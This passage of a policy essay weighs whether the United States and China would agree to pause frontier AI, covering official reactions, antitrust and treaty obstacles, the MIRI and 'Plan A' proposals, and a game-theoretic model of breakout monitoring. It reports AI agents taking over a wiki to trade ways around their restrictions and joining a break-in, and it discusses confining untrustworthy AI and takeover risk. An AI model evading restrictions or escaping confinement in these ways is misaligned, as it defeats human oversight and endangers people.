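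A more official-looking response came on 30 August, while the two governments were preparing their September talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set two conditions for substantive discussions, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account said Washington must separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. It said Washington must also first prove that American AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

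The first condition reflects a fear Xi had expressed in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Beijing has watched Washington justify blacklists and chip restrictions on security grounds, and it suspects that AI safety will be the next justification. The condition is hard to meet because the same advanced chip can train both a commercial chatbot and a military system. American officials can sincerely regard such chips as a threat while also benefiting commercially from withholding them.

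The second condition is more practical. The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements with its AI companies, so it could not have offered the proof in September, but a later administration with binding federal rules could. Beijing didn't treat either condition as absolute, since it sent officials to the first session within weeks, though it may not have counted that session as substantive. The post was also on an affiliated account, which makes it easy to disown, and it reads more like an opening bid than a refusal.

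The harshest reaction followed Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September. He called for negotiations with China, but also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from the country and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them in data centres abroad. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook" in the essay (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

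Amodei had combined a request for cooperation with a plan to hold China back, and this reaction doesn't show which part Beijing was rejecting. Many Americans took it as a rejection of a slowdown, but most of the Chinese criticism was about the plan to hold China back. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, whom Castillo and Chan quote, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute. Two weeks later Guo was milder, saying China was willing to maintain communication with the United States on AI, according to CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026).

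### Why the country behind might accept a freeze, or refuse one

Whether China would agree depends largely on how its officials rate their chances of winning the race. Suppose, for illustration, that they value winning at 100, staying a few months behind for good at 60, and losing decisively at 0. A freeze would keep them a few months behind, which is worth 60. Racing is worth 100 multiplied by their chance of winning, so they should prefer the freeze if they put that chance below 60%.

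If there is also a one-in-ten risk that the race ends with everyone losing control of AI, which they also value at 0, the chance of winning they would need to prefer racing rises to above about 67%, provided that disaster is avoided. But if the United States kept its chip restrictions during the freeze, being behind might be worth only 30, and a one-in-three chance of winning would be enough to make racing as good as the freeze.

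Real officials don't calculate like this, and the values are invented. But the example shows why a follower could reasonably agree or refuse to slow down, and why the terms of an offer could matter more than the sincerity of whoever makes it.

Fear of a decisive American lead is China's strongest reason to agree to a slowdown. If American companies automate AI research first, and have more chips to run the automated researchers on, a lead of a few months could turn into a gap that China never closes. A freeze would prevent this while the gap is still small. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive and author, says the belief that China would carry on if the United States slowed down is "complete BS". He is right that the belief is often stated with little evidence, but his confidence in the opposite view isn't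 much better supported.

China also has reason to fear an accident in an American laboratory. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German software wiki in the spring, where they posted about 18,000 times and exchanged ways to get around their restrictions. Nearly 700 agents from the same company later took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The only Chinese model involved in either incident was an open model from Z.ai, which, according to Xiao, helped to contain the second. Beijing can regulate its own developers, but it would need an agreement to have any influence over what OpenAI trains.

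China's main reason to refuse is that a freeze on AI capabilities might make its inferior position permanent. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, accuses Washington of using the talks to lock other countries into a disadvantage. A freeze would stop China just as it was catching up. It would also leave the United States with more and better chips, so American companies could pull ahead quickly if the agreement collapsed.

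The narrowing gap gives China a reason to keep racing, because it improves China's chances of winning. It also makes a freeze easier to accept, because China would be locking in a deficit of 2.7%, smaller than it would have been in 2023. Whether Chinese leaders would see a freeze that way probably depends on their compute, because a country that expects its chip supply to fall further behind has more to gain from freezing early.

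### What would show that Beijing meant it?

Some Americans suspect Beijing would talk without intending to give anything up. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarises their argument that long negotiations preserve the status quo and make China look like a responsible power. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees the talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up, according to Domino Theory. Observers can test these suspicions by looking for actions that a government would avoid if it only wanted to appear cooperative.

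The choice of negotiators is a useful signal, though a fairly easy one to send. The Americans brought technical experts to Geneva, while China sent foreign-policy specialists (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A Chinese delegation that included people who test frontier models would suggest that Beijing had come to discuss the models, as would a published agenda. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua and favours cooperation, complained in early September that Beijing had not yet set out clear objectives for the dialogue, and that this left Washington to shape it.

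Domestic rules would be stronger evidence, because they would burden Chinese companies before any American had agreed to similar limits. The government could make tests for deception and loss of control compulsory, publish the results, and stop a developer from training a larger model if its current one failed. Many of the pieces already exist. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety.

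Limits on open-weight releases would be harder to interpret. Reports in the summer suggested that China might restrict foreign access to some of its models. Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or about losing valuable know-how, and either concern would lead to the same rule. A ban on releasing dangerous models to anyone, including Chinese users, would be clearer evidence of concern about safety, because a country trying to protect its secrets has no reason to keep a model from its own companies.

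China could show most convincingly that it is willing to slow down by accepting a specific limit on frontier training and letting outsiders check it. Short of that, Beijing could name the terms on which it would accept such a limit, such as an end to some chip restrictions. Many in Washington would call this blackmail, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any exchange of chips for safety promises. But naming terms would at least show that Beijing was willing to discuss limits on development.

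Washington could also ask what China would need in return for a mutual cap on the largest training runs, without offering to accept one. A flat refusal would support Bessent's prediction better than anything now on the public record, and a list of conditions would give the two governments something to negotiate. Before the September session, the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged both governments to use the dialogue to explore pacing.

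## Would the United States agree to slow down?

The United States is ahead in frontier AI, so it has more to give up than China, and it has refused a slowdown more openly. President Trump and his officials have given several reasons for refusing, only some of which would disappear if China agreed to slow down too.

### What the administration says

Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has argued most consistently for keeping the American lead. In May he called it "of utmost importance", according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) describes a similar warning in June. On 8 September he said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". At a Breitbart event that week he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would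 matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Trump's reasons are more mixed. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the AI industry to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether it should. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". He also blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", a reason that would apply even if China had no AI industry.

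Trump went further over the next ten days. He called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and presented himself as the only guardrail it needs (Irish Times, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence*, 2026). He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On the morning of his Washington summit with Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw a gap between these statements and the quieter diplomacy, since Bessent was proposing an incident channel to China in the same week.

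Bessent has left more room for talks with China than the president has. A week after ruling out a pause, he said the government was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, although it had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but acknowledged that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). He also said that the labs must take responsibility for their risks (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). By November he expected the need for "risk management" with China to grow as the technology advanced (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not offer to slow AI development in any of these statements.

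### What it has already done to American companies

The administration has restrained American companies more than its speeches suggest. In the spring Trump put off signing an executive order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar one, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) republished. The order, dated 2 June, asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before releasing them.

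The government has not published the framework that puts the order into practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it a "secret, de facto licensing system", and several groups have demanded its release, some in court. The framework also seems less "voluntary" than the word suggests. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

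These measures controlled who could use the models but did not limit what the companies trained. A lab can keep a model off the market and still use it to build the next one, which is what people who fear recursive self-improvement worry about most. Export controls are also a poor tool for slowing training, because they cover the transfer of technology abroad or to foreigners and do little to restrict what an American company does in its own data centres.

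Even so, the episode counts against Bessent's argument. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American customers lost access to Anthropic's best products while they could still download Chinese ones. Washington accepted that disadvantage without asking Beijing for anything in return. Officials probably did so because they believed this particular danger was real. In April Anthropic had revealed that an unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and Axios describes this as the shock that turned the administration into the industry's gatekeeper. Officials have not yet shown the same belief in the danger of losing control of AI.

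### What a slowdown would cost at home

The stock market may be the largest economic obstacle. In July Axios reported that roughly 40% of the market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth depended on "those same equities". The second figure probably covers all shares. If AI-related shares alone were a third of the country's wealth, the whole market would be more than 80% of it, leaving very little for houses, bonds and other assets.

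On that reading, a 25% fall in AI-related shares would take about 10% off the market and about 3% off national wealth, assuming other shares held steady. That would hurt, and a president who likes to cite the stock market would notice. But it is hard to say how far a slowdown would lower share prices. The labs could keep selling their existing models and might even save money on training. Chipmakers and data-centre builders have more to lose, because investors value them on the expectation that each generation of models will need far more compute than the last.

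Military demand is harder to bargain away. *Exclusive* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes the Indiana Republican as saying that China will "seize the moment and dominate us" if it wins the race. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has argued more narrowly that even a six-day lead matters because it gives the United States time to find and plug holes in its own systems before China has a model that can exploit them. Mast's argument is a good reason not to fall behind, but a weaker objection to a mutual freeze, since neither country would then be getting new models that find new holes.

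After falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon this year declared the company a threat to the American supply chain, using an authority normally reserved for foreign adversaries. In March a court blocked a ban on government use of the company's technology, according to an April report on ArcaMax. Any slowdown that covered military models would have to get past the Pentagon.

Technology companies can block policies they dislike. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, but held back when American technology companies objected. But the companies disagree with one another about pacing. Roytburg cites Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as an executive who has not joined Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. She also points out that a few rich companies could most easily meet extensive testing and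 verification requirements, which gives smaller developers a reason to resist them.

### The legal obstacles

American labs can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products looks much like a cartel's promise to limit output. Violators risk criminal penalties, and customers can sue them for three times their losses.

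Companies that agreed to pause might break antitrust law even if their intentions were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an industry can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A pause agreement would differ in important ways, and a judge might well treat it more leniently, but few company lawyers would want to test that in court. *Coordinated Pausing*, the paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also named antitrust law as a main obstacle to its scheme. When Anthropic endorsed coordinated pacing this summer, it asked first that the mechanism be "lawful".

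David Sacks, who now co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the labs in September that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". That advice is rather odd, because each lab is free to stop on its own, but an agreement between them could bring in the Department of Justice, the president's chosen guardrail.

Antitrust law is a serious barrier to a private deal to slow down, but the government could remove most of it. Congress could order a slowdown or grant an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs still could.

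An agreement with China might also not outlast the president who signs it. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 votes if all 100 take part, more than either party holds. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily, as Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. Chinese negotiators would remember that, and would probably offer less for a promise that might expire with Trump's term in January 2029.

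A middle option is for simple majorities of both houses to approve an agreement as ordinary law. A later president could still try to withdraw, as presidents have from full treaties, but would have to deal with the domestic law that put the agreement into effect. This may be the most realistic route for AI, because Congress would probably have to legislate anyway before officials could limit what private companies train.

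### Who in America wants a slowdown?

Public opinion favours caution. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. 80% chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64% wanted either to wait for proof that superhuman AI was safe or never to have it developed.

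Neither result shows that Americans want a deal with China. Gallup asked people to weigh rules against speed and did not mention a rival, and the institute campaigns for the position it found to be popular. Both surveys were done before the break-ins and resignations of 2026, which have probably made people more worried. The larger doubt is whether people care enough to change their vote.

Politicians on the left have made the strongest calls to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in early September, arguing that if company leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, it is "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward". Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted action "so that we can slow down". On the right, the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to raise AI with Xi and secure a strong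 international agreement. One opinion piece in a conservative outlet is weak evidence of a movement, but it appeals to Trump's idea of himself as a dealmaker, which may be a better way to persuade him than a warning from a lab.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, accepted in September that AI needs "some guardrails, some safety measures", but worried about losing the American edge over China. A credible Chinese commitment would address the main objection he has given.

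The labs have also moved toward supporting a slowdown. Altman said in July that he had talked with White House officials about the "need" to pace AI, and he later told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Amodei proposed to the council that governments begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's commitments. Both men slowed their own companies' work in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), though Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The labs' support depends on their rivals, but because of it the government can no longer argue that a slowdown would be imposed on an unwilling industry.

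The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the advocates more power in Washington. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These could force the administration to explain its unpublished release framework. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the newsletter Transformer (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

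Such a law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Superville and Tang note that even narrow attempts at AI rules in Congress have failed over the years. Congress also cannot negotiate with Beijing. It can more easily pay for research on verification and write antitrust protection into a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to reject. States are acting too, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Those audits would partly meet Chinese commentators' request for proof that American companies face rules too.

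### What if China said yes?

If Beijing offered to freeze frontier training and let American inspectors check, Bessent would no longer have his stated reason for refusing. His deeper fear, that China might pull ahead, should also make the offer attractive, because a freeze would stop the race while the United States is leading.

An American official who fears losing the race should want a reliable freeze more than one who is sure of winning. The invented values used earlier for China can illustrate this. Suppose the official values winning at 100, a freeze that keeps the United States a few months ahead for good at 80, and losing at 0. The official should prefer the freeze unless the chance of winning is above 80%. If there is also a one-in-ten risk that the race ends in a loss of control, also valued at 0, the chance of winning if control is kept has to be above about 89%. But if the official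 expects China to cheat, the freeze might be worth only 50, and racing looks better once that chance is above about 56%, even with the same risk of losing control.

Trump talks as if he expects the United States to keep its lead and doubts that AI will cause a disaster, so he has little reason to accept a freeze, even one that China would honor. He would also still dislike international controls, a freeze would still hurt the stock market, and a treaty would still need two-thirds of the Senate. The Center for American Progress noticed the same ambiguity in Bessent's remark, which could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation or that it would not.

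"The Chinese won't pause" is therefore one of several reasons for not slowing down. It is probably the main reason for Johnson and many members of Congress, and may be for Bessent. It seems secondary for the president, because he gave another reason in the same conversation and has let his officials restrict American models while Chinese models were left unrestricted. A Chinese offer would be more likely to split his party than to persuade him immediately.

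He might still change his mind. He reversed himself on the executive order in less than two weeks, and his officials took control of model releases after they saw what Mythos could do to ordinary software. An accident that convinced him of the danger would probably do more to make the United States slow down than a promise from China would, though he would then need that promise too.

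## What would an agreement contain, and how long could it hold?

If Washington and Beijing both decided to slow down, they could start from two detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a draft treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a "Plan A" in which AI would keep improving under joint supervision until 2035, stop for five years, and then resume.

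In both proposals the two governments declare their AI chips and let each other inspect them. The proposals differ on most other points.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban on large training runs | Shared ceiling on capability that rises until 2035 |
| Research | Ban on work towards more capable general AI | Companies publish their methods, and governments can ban dangerous ones |
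| Number of chips | Governments may cap production | Keeps growing |
| Who decides | A US-Chinese council in which each has a veto | Each country regulates its own companies |
| If someone cheats | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres |
| End | When experts agree that superintelligence would be safe | Restart in 2040, or later if safety problems remain |

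### MIRI's draft: stop until it is safe

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could spend more than 10²³ FLOP on training them further. Companies were already exceeding the 10²⁴ limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

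To make secret training impractical, the draft gives owners 120 days to place any large group of chips in a declared facility. A group is large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one.

Limits on training would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in four years a legal training run could match one that takes 81 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars.

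The draft would require more of Washington than of Beijing, and its authors accept that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead". American companies would have to stop work that much of their market value depends on, and Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for training runs on American soil. Beijing would also have to admit American inspectors and restrict its own researchers.

In return, China would get an equal veto and an end to the risk that American companies extend their lead. It would probably also get more chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips as long as the chips went to inspected sites, which would undo most of the American restrictions that Beijing complains about. But both governments would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, so Washington could still block those sales, and China might not gain the means to make the best chips itself.

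The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend). They also want expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Both governments would have to consent to loosening the limits, so either could keep them in place as long as the other stayed in the agreement.

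Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They reject using AI to solve alignment quickly, because an AI too weak to be dangerous may be unable to do the work, and one strong enough to do it may not be trustworthy. Plan A depends on there being a level in between, where AI can do the work and still be trusted. This is probably the most important disagreement between the two proposals.

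Another objection is that a government able to track chips and researchers could abuse that power. The authors accept this but think a race would be worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They are less reassuring about how quickly a country could break out of the agreement by resuming development suddenly or in secret. If governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead lets chips remain so that people can keep using today's AI, and relies on inspectors and the threat of enforcement.

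The authors don't expect governments to sign the whole text soon. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

### Plan A: slow down, pause and restart

Plan A is a year-by-year story in which American leaders make good decisions while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. It is a recommendation, and Kokotajlo's team gives it only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Because it assumes wise American leaders, it is little help in judging whether a real US government would agree.

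In the story, the two governments make their deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. The plan's authors think 98.5% of existing chips could be found, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan. In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training better models below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time.

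AI development stops in 2035, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level then work on alignment inside data centres that are very hard to escape from. Their capability is meant to be low enough for confinement to work even if they turn out to be untrustworthy. Development resumes in 2040, but the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo).

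The plan also requires companies to publish how they train their models, though not the models themselves. A post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the AI testing organisation METR, welcomes this because outside scientists could notice dangerous practices they would not have known to ask about. But the post also says that publication would wipe out most of the companies' valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

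The deal would appeal to China largely because it would enforce a tie in a race that Plan A projects China would otherwise be losing, and would give it access to American methods. China's share of the world's compute would also rise from 8% before the deal to 20% by 2040, while the American share would fall from 80% to 35%, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan. A tie would be worth less to China if it expects to catch up anyway.

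Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. If he is right, Washington could start before China agrees.

### Why restart at all?

Plan A restarts development partly on the grounds that any agreement is unlikely to last for decades. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two. Astral Codex Ten adds that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model that needs a huge data centre today might eventually need only a university's computers. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could also gain a decisive advantage, though Plan A calculates that this would take more than a decade.

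MIRI's authors would rather risk the collapse of a long agreement than restart too early. The AI Futures Project disagrees, but in replies to readers it called a longer halt "a serious proposal" that might even be better than its own plan.

### What if Plan A collapses?

The main danger in Plan A is that chips pile up while it is in force. The world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the plan's own estimate that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. If it took a year with the chips available at the start, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040, leaving other governments almost no time to react.

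To address this problem, the paper proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the other's new data centres, and compute would return to roughly its earlier level.

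Forethought doubts that a government would destroy a rival's data centres after catching it cheating. The fear of retaliation that underlies nuclear deterrence would stop China from attacking American data centres, since it would lose its own in return, along with much of an economy that by then ran on AI. China would also fall further behind. Each country would be left with the older chips it keeps in storage, and China's compute would drop from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

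Forethought suggests limiting the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. It isn't sure that this would be safer overall, because software advances leak more easily to secret projects. But starting with a limit on chips seems sensible, because governments could add more later if needed, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres.

Forethought also worries that a failed Plan A would leave China better placed to win the race that followed. It still thinks the plan would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance.

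Publishing AI research could also help someone discover how to build superintelligence on ordinary computers. One reader raised this objection and wanted Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories, with penalties for spreading the results. The AI Futures Project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, although it was open to tighter rules if governments would support them.

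Others said that tracking every AI chip would require a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that people in the technology industry often mistake ordinary regulation for dictatorship. Only a few companies design or make these chips, and governments already control who may buy them, so the surveillance objection seems weaker than Forethought's.

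Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspectors can report whether each side is complying, but inspection does not give either side a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

### Bringing in other countries

An agreement between only the United States and China would slow AI for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would catch up with the present frontier in a couple of years. They expect most governments to join if the two countries go first, partly because only members could own large groups of AI chips or make new chips. Members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and could impose sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means, which presumably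 include sabotage or force.

Some countries would have to join early because of what they manufacture. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would not want it to sign a treaty as a separate state. The MIRI draft's solution is modeled on nuclear policy. Taiwan does not belong to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement that involves the United States.

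In Plan A, other countries become observers with little voting power. They get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI alone. This underestimates how much the plan depends on them. The United States and China would need Taiwanese and Dutch help to control the supply of chips, and Canada and Mongolia would have to host data centres that a foreign power had promised to destroy in a crisis.

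More countries would also make Plan A's threat harder to carry out. Forethought argues that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and others within China's. The United States would then need China's help to stop a dangerous European project, because it could destroy only some of the data centres itself.

### How long before cheating pays?

An agreement also has to leave each side enough time to respond to a breakout. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much time there would be. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. In the simplest version of the model:

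follower's speed = own research + (diffusion rate × gap)

If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks, so it slows down and takes longer to catch up than you would expect from the size of the lead. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, the diffusion rate is *δ* and the starting gap is *G*, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its progress from diffusion at first, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

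This fits Kokotajlo's idea that the United States could slow down first, but it isn't independent evidence, because Gan took both the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and worked out the share of diffusion from them.

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly restarts. The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan assumes at first that the leader can restart immediately. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but compute keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more chips and catches up sooner.

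Whether cheating pays also depends on what each government gains or loses. Gan gives both countries the same invented values:

- 3.2 for a secret breakout that the other side doesn't answer in time
- 2.5 for a pause that both sides keep
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for staying paused while the other side advances

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint. With monitoring, the leader can resume racing if it discovers a breakout in time, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32%.

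Monitoring costs money, however, and cooperation can hold only as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country no more than it gains by cooperating. That gain is 2.5 minus 1.0, or 1.5. At Gan's assumed price for monitoring, the response window has to be at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
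|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The window passes its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the monitoring would cost both countries more than the agreement was worth to them.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates like the one in the model, but if that government cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. A cautious leader might want a 90% chance of catching a breakout in time. By Gan's formula, that would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even on the first day, so his dates are too optimistic for such a government.

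### What would lengthen or shorten the clock?

How long an agreement could hold depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If the cost were halved, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could hold until month 31.8. After that, a cheat could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule at month 36, when Gan's pause ends. If the cost were doubled, the window would have to be 13.79 months, but it is only 12 months at the start, so the two countries could never reach an agreement.

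Joint safety research also helps an agreement last longer. If the follower had to match the leader's safety work, and inspectors could confirm it, a pause would be safer and therefore worth more to both sides. In Gan's illustration, this extends the limit on cooperation to month 25.5. Slow decisions shorten it, to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

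Countries closer in strength have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at Gan's original price. At half that price, the two countries could at least begin one. This complicates Plan A because giving China more compute makes the deal more attractive to Beijing but also speeds up a Chinese breakout.

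A more dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to keep. Gan tried a version in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to restart, and the rival would know it. So the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

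All these dates depend on illustrative inputs. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control of AI. He also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In his main example, even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, so the breakout achieves nothing if only finishing first matters. The model is better evidence that growing compute shortens the time to respond than that an agreement would fail in month 19.

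Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout. If each side expects the other to race, neither gains by pausing alone, even after both have accepted the agreement and paid for monitoring. The model therefore does not predict that two governments would cooperate whenever they could.

### Could a pause last five years?

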